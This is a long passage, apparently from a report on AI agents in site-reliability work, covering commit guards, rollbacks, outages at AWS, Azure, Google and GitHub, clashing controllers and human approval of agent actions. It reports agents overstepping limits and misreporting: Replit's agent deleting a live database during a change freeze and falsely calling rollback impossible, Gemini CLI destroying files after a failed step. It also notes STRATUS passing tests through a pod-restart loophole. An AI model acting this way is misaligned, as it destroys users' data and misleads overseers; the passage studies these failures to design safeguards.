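| Only A has changed | Database | Database | A's packets take the good link |
| After the change | Database | A | All packets take the good link |

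The agent therefore has to change A, confirm that the new route is in use, and only then change B. If a plan sends both commands at once, either change could take effect first. With ten routers there are 1,022 possible mixtures of old and new configurations, and a verifier would have to check all of them unless the operator set the order in advance.

Sometimes there is no safe order in which to update routers one at a time. Suppose packets from S to D must pass through a firewall, F, and the operator wants to replace the route S–P–F–Q–D with S–Q–F–P–D. Packets will skip the firewall if S or P is updated first, and loop if F or Q is. The operator can instead install the new rules alongside the old ones and have S mark each packet with which set to follow, provided the routers have room for both.

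Bilal and colleagues consider finding a new configuration easier than deploying it without temporary violations. Microsoft is still working on a related problem in its Azure cloud. After an incident with the gateways that link customers' own networks to Azure, it plans a safeguard that will update backup gateways only after the first ones have fully restored their routes. Microsoft expects to finish it in March 2027, according to its *Azure status history*.

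A verifier's proof applies only to its model of the network, so it won't reveal a faulty cable, a bug in a router's software or a change that someone made directly on a device. A reachability check also leaves out capacity, so a route over a link too small for the traffic would pass. Bilal and colleagues add that a verifier's success in ordinary network engineering doesn't show that an agent has used it successfully.

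### When the system changes while the agent plans

Suppose the agent reads at 14:00 that A's link is working. At 14:03 an engineer takes the link out of service for maintenance, and at 14:04 the agent sends the reroute. The plan was correct when the agent made it. A commit guard is meant to prevent this by running a check at the moment of the change.

In the database test described earlier, Zheng and colleagues compared three guards. The one that tests stated safety conditions never blocked a safe operation, the one that watches for any change to the record blocked 80 per cent of safe operations, and the one that watches the whole system for changes blocked them all. The three were equally good at stopping the kinds of unsafe operation they were designed for. If an engineer merely corrected the description of A's link, only the guard that tests conditions would let the reroute through. In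 a busier test, sixteen programs kept making changes, 70 per cent of which were harmless. Agents safely completed 77.8 per cent of attempts with the guard that tests conditions, 33.5 per cent with the one that watches the record, and 3.5 per cent with the one that watches the whole system.

The check and the change have to be a single step. When Zheng and colleagues separated the two and forced another change in between, 45.5 per cent of operations were unsafe, the same as with no check. With more natural timing, the rate was at most 0.2 per cent. A single step is difficult to arrange when the relevant facts are in different systems. If the shop records maintenance in a separate calendar, an engineer could add an entry just after the guard has read the calendar but before the change is made.

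The guard also needs its own record of what the agent saw. When it relied on a version number supplied by the agent, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7 per cent of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown, and sometimes the wrong number matched the new version.

The guard that tests conditions missed five hazards, one of which involved deleting a file that was in use. The file had no users when the agent decided to delete it, but another job then started using it. That use was recorded in a different table, and all three guards allowed the deletion. Adding the missing condition prevented the deletion if the job had finished registering its use. If the job was still registering, the guard allowed the deletion in all 100 trials. The problem disappeared only when both programs had to take the same lock before proceeding.

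A blocked agent may try again. The models repeated the unsafe operation 48.2 per cent of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data. This fell to 1.6 per cent when the guard reported the failed condition and the current value. The guard would have blocked the repeated attempts too, but they waste time during an outage.

### What a small trial can miss

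After passing these checks, the reroute might begin as a canary release that moves 5 per cent of the database traffic to A's link for ten minutes. This tests the real network, so it could expose the faulty cable or software bug that the verifier's model left out.

A small trial could also miss a lack of capacity. Suppose A's link can carry 10 gigabits per second and already carries 6, and the change would add 5 more of database traffic. Moving 5% of that traffic in the trial raises the load to 6.25 gigabits per second, and moving half raises it to 8.5. Neither step causes trouble, but moving all of it requires 11, so the link starts to drop packets. The operator could predict this from the link's load, but not from the error rate during the trial.

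A short trial can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects a fraction $q$ of requests, the chance that a trial of $n$ requests includes at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a service receives 100 requests a second, a trial of a change on 5 per cent of them covers 3,000 requests in ten minutes. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has about a 26 per cent chance of appearing during that trial. After the full rollout, the same fault would affect about 860 requests a day.

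A gradual rollout can miss a fault that needs a particular event to trigger it. Google released new code for Google Cloud region by region from 29 May 2025, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), such a change entered the system on 12 June. It reached every region within seconds, rather than gradually as the code had, and the code crashed. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* notes that users also reported problems with Spotify and Discord.

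Other faults appear after a delay. Many websites, and many of Microsoft's own services, receive their traffic through Microsoft's Azure Front Door service. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe how a faulty customer configuration passed every stage of its rollout on 29 October 2025. It crashed the servers only later, during a background clean-up task. By then the configuration had spread worldwide, and the system had saved it as the "last known good" version, the one used for automatic rollback.

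Microsoft has since made servers finish processing a configuration before they report success, which should expose this kind of fault within ten seconds. It also lengthened the rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45 minutes, and added a separate process on each server that loads every new configuration first and carries no customer traffic. Microsoft later reported that the work on configuration rollout and on protecting the servers was complete.

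An outage earlier that month, on 9 October, had a different cause. The rollout system correctly blocked faulty data, but engineers bypassed the system during a manual clean-up. None of these accounts mentions an AI agent, but an agent able to bypass the staged rollout could cause the same kind of failure.

### STRATUS and its undo stack

If the reroute fails, the operator needs a quick way to reverse it. In the earlier example, making wrong repairs quick to undo saved far more time than making the agent slightly more accurate. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system built around undoing wrong repairs easily. Clark and colleagues included Stratus among the agents they tested in SREGym.

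STRATUS follows a rule called transactional no-regression, which requires a failed repair to leave the system no worse than before. It gives each state $s$ of the system a severity score:

$$\mu(s) = w_1 \times \text{alerts} + w_2 \times \text{missed service targets} + w_3 \times \text{unhealthy machines}$$

The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Before a repair, the agent records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and recalculates the severity score. If the score is the same or lower, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes them all, which restores the old score. The severity after any number of attempts is therefore no higher than at the start.

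This argument assumes that only one agent at a time can change the system and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. It also applies only between attempts. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a repair with faulty software raises the severity from 15 to 30, and customers would experience the worse state until the undo returns it to 15. The severity score also omits anything that doesn't trigger an alert or one of the other two measures. In the checkout example, the unreadable orders might not have affected the score.

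STRATUS stores each change on a stack with the state it replaced, and undoes the most recent change first. This is the right order for the reroute, where the agent changed router A and then router B. When B is restored first, both routers briefly send packets straight to the database. Restoring A first would create the loop again.

STRATUS rejects commands it cannot undo or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Kubernetes makes many changes easy to reverse, because STRATUS can restore the old description of the desired state and the cluster then returns to that state.

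Chen and colleagues tested how much the undo helped on AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 | 812 seconds |

The best competing agent solved six of the 13 problems. Thirteen problems are too few for a precise success rate, but the gap between three and nine problems solved suggests that failed repairs make later ones harder. On ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, but it solved eight of those only by using the loophole of restarting pods.

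STRATUS relied heavily on its undo, needing at least one retry on more than 80 per cent of the AIOpsLab problems and at least five on more than 30 per cent. On a live service, customers would feel the effects of every failed attempt. STRATUS's success rates measure whether faults were repaired, not how accurately each undo restored the system. Bilal and colleagues found no independent test of an agent's rollback.

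### Restoring the agent along with its work

Undoing an agent's changes can leave the agent with a false picture of the system. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which a false picture also hindered recovery. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI failed to create a folder but continued as if it had succeeded. It then moved the user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in that folder. Vanlightly concludes that recovery should not depend on the agent that made the mistake, because the same error can make the repair fail.

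*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files and its context, the text it is working from, at each decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can restore both from an earlier point and continue with a short note on what it tried and why that failed. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini each completed more tasks with this system than by carrying on, starting again with notes, or screening each action for safety. However, the agent decides when to go back, so it will carry on if it has not noticed its mistake. The system also cannot restore files outside the agent's workspace, recall a network request or reverse a change in an outside service.

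*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this limit in five systems that save and restore agents. A restored system can combine parts from different times, because restoring an agent does not reset the outside world. An agent might return to an old configuration while its notes still say the configuration passed its tests, although those tests were run on a newer one. Or it might return to a point before it made a payment and pay again.

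Services often guard against repeated actions by recognising identical requests. Experiments reported in *ACRFence* (2026) found that restored agents word their requests differently, so the service treats a repeat as new. *ACRFence* proposes using a language model to compare the meaning of each irreversible request with a record of earlier ones, though the model could be wrong.

Tools for undoing an agent's changes are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that keep memory between tasks, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could reverse an effect on the outside world. Some newer systems record a compensating action for each remote change, such as a refund for a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that all of these systems still depend on what the outside provider allows when they try to undo an effect outside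 the system.

### Effects that no rollback reverses

Some changes have effects that remain after an operator restores every setting.

| Change | What the operator can still do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data that has no backup | Rebuild it from other records | Gaps that no other record fills |
| Exposing a password or token | Replace it | Copies of whatever an outsider read or took |
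| Sending a message | Send a correction | The recipient's knowledge of the first message |
| Removing a column from a database | Restore it from a backup | The loss of values added since the backup |

The last row shows a schema change, which alters the structure of a database. Adding an empty column is usually easy to reverse, but removing a column destroys the data in it. A change of format can be just as hard to reverse once customers have saved new data. In the checkout example, rolling back the program did not convert the orders that version 42 had already written.

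An operator has to prepare for these cases. Vanlightly recommends logging each operation before applying it, keeping old versions of data, recording corrections instead of overwriting entries, and storing backups that the agent cannot alter. Such backups matter because a single request can delete a database along with its ordinary backups, as happened at PocketOS. Restoring a backup can still lose changes made after it was taken. If the shop backs up its data every hour and takes 300 orders an hour, it could lose up to about 300 orders.

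Vanlightly also describes the opposite error. Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze on all changes, then told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data.

### When the undo fails

Undoing a change usually relies on the control plane, which the change itself may have disabled. If the agent reaches the routers over the same network that it is rerouting, a routing loop could cut it off before it can reverse the change. Some routers can protect against this by automatically restoring their old configuration unless the operator confirms the new one within a few minutes. The timer runs on the router, so it works even when nobody can reach the router.

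Several of these problems coincided in the Azure Front Door outage of 29 October. It lasted nearly nine hours and also disrupted the Azure Portal, the website where customers manage their cloud services (InfoQ, 2025). The saved "last known good" version contained the fault. Each crashed server also had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about four and a half hours, according to Tiwari and colleagues. Microsoft then blocked configuration changes until 5 November while it added safeguards, so customers presumably could not reverse their own recent mistakes in the usual way.

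Recovery can itself overload a system. During the Google outage, engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished rolling out a switch that disabled the faulty code within 40. Smaller regions began to recover, but in some larger ones so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed, according to a copy of Google's report published by its customer Ventrata. An operator can avoid this by restarting programs in small groups, but recovery is then slower.

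An undo can also be wrong because something else has changed in the meantime. If an engineer has unplugged B's faulty link to repair it, restoring the shop's old routes would send every order over the disconnected link. STRATUS uses a lock to prevent its own agents from making changes at the same time, but the lock does not stop an engineer or an unrelated program from making changes.

If an agent raises the number of checkout servers from six to ten, and the autoscaler adjusts the number again before someone undoes the agent's change, the two common ways of undoing it fail differently. Bindschaedler's microkernel reverses a change in capacity by making the opposite change, while STRATUS restores the state it saved.

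| What the autoscaler did | Servers after the opposite change | Servers after restoring the saved state |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced 10 to 6 because demand fell | 2 | 6 |
| Raised 10 to 14 because demand rose | 10 | 6 |

If demand fell, applying the opposite change leaves the shop with a third of the servers it needs, while restoring the saved state happens to give the right number. If demand rose, both methods remove servers that customers are using, and restoring the saved state removes twice as many as the opposite change. A commit guard could block the undo whenever the number of servers is no longer ten, but someone would then have to work out how many the service needs now.

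## How automatic controllers cause outages together

In the last example, the agent and the autoscaler each had a good reason to change the number of checkout servers, and neither made a mistake. The harm came from undoing one change without allowing for the other. The best-documented outages of this kind involve conventional programs, which have run online services for much longer than agents have.

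### The AWS outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service that many AWS customers and other AWS services use. To connect to it, a program first looks up the service's network address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. Each DynamoDB name points to a large, changing group of load balancers, which spread requests across servers, so AWS updates the DNS records automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how this automation erased DynamoDB's address in Northern Virginia.

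The automation has two parts. A Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which specifies which of them to use and how much traffic each should get. Enactors then apply the plan to the DNS records. AWS runs three independent Enactors in separate zones, so that updates continue if one fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than the one it just applied.

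Late on 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow because it kept retrying some of its updates. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them and began its clean-up. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main domain name for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one, because its check of the plan's age was out of date by then. The clean-up deleted the old plan while it was in use, which removed every network address for that name.

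From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, no program could make a new connection to DynamoDB through that address. The automation could not repair the empty record, because losing the active plan had prevented every Enactor from applying another. By 12:38 a.m. engineers had traced the outage to DNS, and by 2:25 they had restored the records.

The disruption continued for almost twelve more hours. AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its physical machines. A management program holds a lease on each machine, which is a temporary claim that it must keep renewing. Renewal required DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. The program stopped making progress, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. At 4:14 engineers limited incoming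 work and began restarting the program's hosts, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28, but a backlog of network settings delayed connections to new servers until 10:36.

Because of that backlog, the system that checks the health of load balancers and the servers behind them brought new servers into use before their network settings had arrived, so its checks alternately failed and passed. Each failure removed working equipment from DNS until the next check succeeded. The alternating results overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic switch away from entire zones, which removed more working capacity. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic switching, and the healthy equipment came back into service.

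AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a switch between zones.

### Which lessons apply to agents

No AI agent took part in this outage. All the programs AWS describes followed fixed rules, but several of their weaknesses would be at least as serious in an agent.

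The slow Enactor acted on an old check, and an agent that investigates for several minutes is more exposed to this problem. If other programs change a setting at random, on average once every ten minutes, the chance of at least one change in the $t$ minutes between a check and an action is

$$1 - e^{-t/10}$$

The chance is 0.2 per cent with a gap of one second and 78 per cent with a gap of 15 minutes. A commit guard would remove most of this risk.

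The clean-up deleted a plan because it was old, without checking whether it was in use. An agent told to remove old resources could easily make the same mistake. Recovery also depended on broken systems. Engineers had to repair internal tools before they could continue the recovery, and the AWS service that issues temporary credentials had errors until 1:19 a.m. An agent that relied on that service in the affected region might have been unable to log in.

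Other lessons apply less well to agents. Once AWS corrects the Enactor's code, all three copies will use the correction every time they run. An agent may choose different steps the next time, so correcting its mistake in one incident gives much less assurance. However, an agent might have recognised that an empty address list for a busy database must be wrong, while an Enactor could only apply plans. A fixed rule against publishing an empty record would also have caught the error, and more reliably.

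### Two controllers that are each stable alone

The AWS outage began with an unlucky coincidence of timing. Controllers can also fail together without one, just by correcting the same error.

Suppose a service is short of $x_t$ servers at step $t$, where a negative number means it has too many. Its controller adds a fraction $k$ of the shortage it saw one step earlier:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-1}$$

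When $k$ is above one quarter, the service swings between too few servers and too many, and each step multiplies the size of the swings by $\sqrt{k}$. The swings therefore die away if $k$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

A controller with $k = 0.6$ is stable, because its swings shrink by about 23 per cent a step. But two such controllers acting on the same shortage behave like a single controller with $k = 1.2$, and the swings grow by about 10 per cent a step. The table starts with a sudden shortage of 100 servers.

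| Step | Shortage with one controller | Shortage with two controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | −20 | −140 |
| 6 | −6 | 191 |
| 9 | 9 | −255 |
| 12 | −6 | 333 |

With two controllers, the first correction adds 120 servers, which is 20 too many. The next adds another 120, because the controllers are still responding to the shortage they saw before the first batch arrived. Each controller would pass a test on its own. A real service has a minimum and a maximum number of servers, so the swings would not grow forever, but the service could still alternate between those limits.

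With $n$ identical controllers, each must have a $k$ below $1/n$, so adding a controller may make the existing ones unsafe even if their settings stay the same. Slower measurements also lower the limit. If a single controller sees the shortage two steps late instead of one, the largest safe $k$ falls from 1 to about 0.62, and at three steps to about 0.45. An agent that takes longer to investigate than an autoscaler would therefore have to make smaller corrections or measure the shortage again just before acting.

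Controllers that manage different services can still interfere with one another if they need the same resource. *The Cluster That Learned to Plan Ahead* (Sheshadri, 2026) describes a flash sale that started 20 minutes early at an unnamed company. Autoscalers for more than 150 services, each responding correctly to its own service's load, requested more capacity at once, and dozens of those services needed new machines. The program that supplies machines stalled under the burst of requests, and the new capacity arrived four minutes later.

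### Overloads that outlast their trigger

A metastable failure sustains itself after its trigger has ended. The AWS program that renewed leases failed in this way. DynamoDB was back at 2:25, but the program remained stuck until engineers intervened almost two hours later. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an earlier study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, in which retries (repeated requests) helped sustain more than half. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable.

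*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces these failures to components that disturb one another as each tries to return to normal. In the paper's simulation of a retry storm, a server can answer 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. If a request gets no answer, the client sends it again every four steps. The system recovers from a small surge in demand, but after a larger one the backlog keeps growing even though demand has returned to 30.

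The tipping point follows from the spare capacity. If $P$ requests are waiting, clients send about $P/4$ retries per step. These fill the five spare places once

$$P > (35 - 30) \times 4 = 20$$

Beyond that point, the server spends more of its time answering repeats of requests it has already handled, so new requests wait longer and generate more retries. Removing spare capacity lowers the threshold. If the server normally received 34 requests per step, four waiting requests would be enough to cross it.

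Operators usually stop a retry storm by turning customers away. Farahbakhsh and colleagues show two less disruptive remedies. Clients can wait longer after each failed attempt, or the server can put first attempts in a separate queue and answer them before any retries. Both let the server clear its backlog, and the retries then stop.

Retries multiply when several programs in a chain each retry failed calls. If each of three programs tries a failed call up to four times, one click by a customer can produce 4³ = 64 calls to the last service. An agent that repeats failed steps would add another layer of retries.

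GitHub, which stores software projects for developers, had an outage of nearly eight hours on 17 August 2026, in which an ineffective autoscaler combined with two kinds of retry. Hochstein examines the company's technical account in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Surfing Complexity, 2026). Traffic reached a new peak, and a helper program running alongside one of the services reached its limit on simultaneous requests. The autoscaler monitored the service but not the helper's limits, so it failed to add capacity properly. The overload spread to load balancers, and users could no longer log in.

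Retries between GitHub's own systems then put more load on the load balancers. Separately, a hidden bug in the code editor VS Code made it resend failed requests to the service that issues access tokens for GitHub's coding assistant. Requests to that service rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Updating every user's editor during an outage was impractical, so engineers blocked the requests and let them back in gradually. In *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), GitHub promises to limit retries across its services.

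An earlier GitHub outage, on 6 August, shows how a repair could start the same process. According to Surfing Complexity's *GitHub has another tough day* (2026), a routine deployment took some copies of a service offline while replacing them. The remaining copies became overloaded and crashed, and the failure spread to other services. GitHub says a shortage of capacity caused the outage, not a change to its code. A rollback by an agent also replaces running copies, often when a service is already struggling. If ten servers are each 85 per cent busy and the agent replaces two at a time, the other eight would have to run at 106 per cent of their capacity.

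Restarting failed servers can be just as difficult. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that on 12 November 2026, more than 80 per cent of the servers in a Microsoft 365 network gateway stopped responding in less than two hours. The gateway had taken on traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat service, and nearly 14 per cent of its capacity was offline when a software defect dating from July appeared. Microsoft's systems then sent the failed servers' requests to the remaining ones. With 80 per cent of the servers down, each remaining server would receive five times its usual share.

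Restored servers failed again as soon as the waiting traffic reached them. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* reports that mail servers outside Microsoft also kept resending undelivered messages, so each server had a queue waiting when it came back. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft planned afterwards to shrink its failure zones and change how it redistributes traffic.

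### A manager that kept switching off working servers

Metastable failures can occur without retries. Farahbakhsh and colleagues analysed an incident at a large gaming platform, where a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent the manager a regular signal, called a heartbeat. When a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager treated that server as crashed, put it to sleep and woke an idle one.

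After some servers crashed, the rest became so busy that they missed heartbeats, and the manager put them to sleep as well. Servers went to sleep at once but took longer to wake because the platform had to prepare a virtual machine. Too few others were therefore running when the newly woken servers came online, so these became overloaded and missed heartbeats too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

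The proposed remedy changes only the timing. The manager wakes a replacement immediately but delays the sleep command:

$$\text{delay before sleep} > \text{time to wake a server} + \text{heartbeat timeout}$$

If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10 seconds, the manager must wait more than 70 seconds. By then the replacements have taken over some of the load, and the servers that were only busy can send heartbeats again.

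Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that this works in their model, but they do not report a trial on the gaming platform. The proof assumes that crashes eventually stop and that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. The manager also needs a reliable estimate of how long servers take to wake, which may rise sharply when many services request machines at once, as in Sheshadri's example.

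Operators can also use their analysis to look for possible metastable failures in advance. They draw an arrow from one component to another if the first changes something the second reads, and mark the arrow if the change can push the second away from its goal. They prove that, under their assumptions, a metastable failure requires a closed loop of marked arrows. An autoscaler adds only a few arrows, but an agent with general command-line access could add one to almost every component, which would make it very hard to rule out such a loop. Giving the agent only narrow tools keeps the number of arrows small enough to check.

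But the people drawing the map have to know which connections exist, and few designers would have included room temperature in a map of their software. In one incident that Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite, the air conditioning failed and a processor overheated. A temperature controller put the overheated machine to sleep, and a load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work.

### Conflicts between functions in mobile networks

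The functions that tune a self-organising mobile network can also undo each other's changes. One function may raise the signal level at which phones leave a crowded cell, so that they switch to a neighbouring cell sooner. If phones then switch too early and lose their connection, another function, meant to prevent dropped calls, lowers the level, and the cell becomes crowded again.

Open radio networks make such conflicts more likely because their standard interfaces let an operator run control applications from different suppliers on one controller. Each supplier can test its own application but may never see the others. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, distinguishes three types of conflict.

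| Type | What happens | Example | How an operator can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two applications set the same parameter | Both set the signal level at which phones switch cells | Compare commands before applying them |
| Indirect | They set different parameters that affect the same thing | One tilts an antenna and another changes the switching level, and both move the cell's edge | Record in advance which parameters affect which measurements |
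| Implicit | One application's goal harms another's in a way that the parameters do not reveal | One saves energy while another guarantees capacity | Watch performance after each change |

*xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) gives an example of the third type. One application switches off radio units to save energy while another tries to provide capacity for high-bandwidth services.

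Some invented figures show how two reasonable rules can produce an endless cycle. Two cells cover the same area. The energy application switches one off when both are less than 35 per cent busy, and the capacity application switches it on again when the remaining cell is more than 60 per cent busy. One evening both cells are 33 per cent busy, so the energy application switches one off. The other is then 66 per cent busy, so the capacity application switches the first back on. Both cells return to 33 per cent, and the cycle starts again. Every cycle moves callers from one cell to another, which risks dropping their calls. If $a$ is the threshold for switching off and $b$ is the one for switching on, the operator can prevent the cycle by requiring

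$$2a \le b$$

With $b$ at 60 per cent, $a$ must be no higher than 30. Neither supplier can work this out without knowing the other's threshold.

*xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* sorts most earlier remedies into two groups, prioritisation and training before use. One design adds a module to the shared controller to detect conflicts and another to resolve them. Another design, COMIX, groups related parameters and records how they affect network performance. It depends heavily on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, so conflicts that the twin fails to reproduce could go unresolved.

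Giving the capacity application priority would end the cycle in the example by keeping both cells on, but the operator would lose the energy saving. Lowering $a$ is the better solution, but the operator would not find it by setting a fixed priority. An agent that could read both applications' settings might suggest this change, and the operator could check the suggestion with one line of arithmetic.

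### Many copies of one model

Two controllers with the same rule can fail together even if they never interact. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* describes how one of Google's London data centres lost power on 20 October 2026, although it had two supply lines, batteries and diesel generators. Engineers had opened a circuit breaker on line B for maintenance when a cable on line A failed. Two controllers were supposed to start the generators if both lines lost voltage. Line B still had voltage up to the open breaker, so its sensor correctly gave a normal reading and neither controller started the generators, although no power was reaching the building.

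Google had installed the second controller in case the first failed. But both used the same logic and produced the same wrong result, so the generators never started. When the batteries ran down, Google's systems moved the work to other zones in the region, which overloaded them. Google Cloud (2026) reports that engineers have since made the controllers check the breaker as well as the voltage.

An operator that runs one agent in each of three zones could face the same problem. Suppose each agent makes a harmful decision in a fraction $p$ of incidents. In a simple model, the agents all make the same decision with probability $\rho$ and otherwise decide independently. The chance that all $n$ agents go wrong together is

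$$\rho\,p + (1-\rho)\,p^n$$

With $p = 0.1$, three independent agents all go wrong in one incident in 1,000. With $\rho = 0.5$, all three go wrong in about one in 20. Tests of a single agent cannot reveal the difference, because each agent is right 90 per cent of the time in both cases. If one working zone can keep the service running, this correlation makes a full outage about 50 times as likely.

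Agents could make the same mistake because they run on the same model, follow the same outdated runbook or read the same false log entry. An operator that moves all its agents to a new model on the same day could also introduce a new mistake in all of them. It could instead try the new model in one zone first, as it would with any other software.

Tests by Clark and colleagues offer some evidence of such correlation. Stratus and Claude Code, two quite different agents running on the same model, both repeatedly overlooked the faulty front page of an online shop. Using several models, as the Kiro team does for ambiguous judgements, should help, but perhaps less than expected, because agents running on models from three companies all tended to settle on the first plausible cause. Clark and colleagues tested one agent at a time on problems chosen to be difficult, so their results do not give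 a value for $\rho$ or show how several agents would behave on the same live system.

Using different models also does not help much if every agent starts work at the same moment. A regional fault could trigger thousands of alerts, and the agents investigating them might overload the log search they all need. An operator can give each agent a random delay before it starts and limit how many investigate at once.

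### Agents that undo each other's repairs

Agents with different tasks can repeatedly undo each other's changes without making any mistake about the facts. Suppose the checkout agent rolls the shop back from version 42 to version 41 because customers are waiting too long. A release agent, which keeps every server on the latest approved version, finds version 41, treats it as a failed installation and reinstalls version 42. Checkout slows down, and the first agent rolls the shop back again.

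Both agents can confirm that they succeeded, because response time is normal after each rollback and every server runs the approved version after each installation. If the operator grants agents more authority for a high success rate, as in Malik's scheme, both could earn it by repeating the same two repairs all night. The operator could detect the problem by counting how often the same incident returns.

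Some goals conflict whatever the agents do. For example, a service might have enough work to keep 240 servers fully busy. One agent must keep servers less than 50 per cent busy so that requests are fast, which takes more than 480 servers. Another must keep them more than 60 per cent busy to control cost, which allows fewer than 400. No number of servers satisfies both. Farahbakhsh and colleagues would call these controllers incompatible, and an operator can find such conflicts by comparing the targets before either agent starts. The two checkout agents, by contrast, could both meet their targets if someone withdrew approval for version 42.

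Agents may be poor at recognising such a loop while they are part of it, since those tested in SREGym never explained how the conditions behind a retry storm interacted. Unlike an autoscaler, however, an agent can read why someone made a change. If the checkout agent had to record its rollback and the reason where the release agent would find them, the release agent could leave version 41 in place and ask an engineer what to do.

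A stricter remedy is a lock that lets only one agent at a time control the version and lasts until that agent has finished monitoring the result. The lock has to apply to every program that can change the version, not just the agents from one supplier. It also has to expire, in case an agent crashes while holding it. Expiring locks are much like the leases in the AWS outage, so the operator has to decide what happens when the lock service fails and thousands of locks expire together. If any agent may act once a lock has expired, all the agents could start making changes during the same outage.

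## Whether people can take over from a failing agent

If several agents make conflicting changes during an outage, someone has to notice, stop them and finish the repair. Even Tane, who wants agents to handle most incidents alone, expects an engineer to take over the ones the agents cannot solve. Operators also rely on people to approve an agent's changes beforehand and to switch the agent off, but they rarely test whether people can do any of these tasks well.

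### Approving an agent's changes

Approval fatigue is the habit of accepting requests without reading them because there are so many. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. An engineer might approve a bad rollback without opening it because of approval fatigue, or read the whole proposal and believe it because of automation bias.

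Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how often people approve harmful requests. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent doing office work, half of which would have broken a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user lets the agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file it built from the full invoices. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the file came from. Similarly, the rollback request in the checkout example looked harmless unless the engineer knew how version 42 had been saving orders.

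Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

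Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

Twelve decisions are too few to cause much fatigue, and half of the requests were harmful, which probably kept people alert. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. At the rates for the best screen, a reviewer would stop seven or eight of the harmful requests, reject about 140 harmless ones and spend more than nine hours on the review. With the short description, she would stop four or five harmful requests and reject about 80 harmless ones in half the time. A reviewer who sees so few harmful requests may also become less careful. But an engineer knows her own service much better than these volunteers knew their scenarios.

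Asking people less often may not make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those who judged every action let through about 40 per cent of those seven. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw only 11 prompts on average but let through about 60 per cent. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they usually agreed. The two arrangements differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show why the second did worse.

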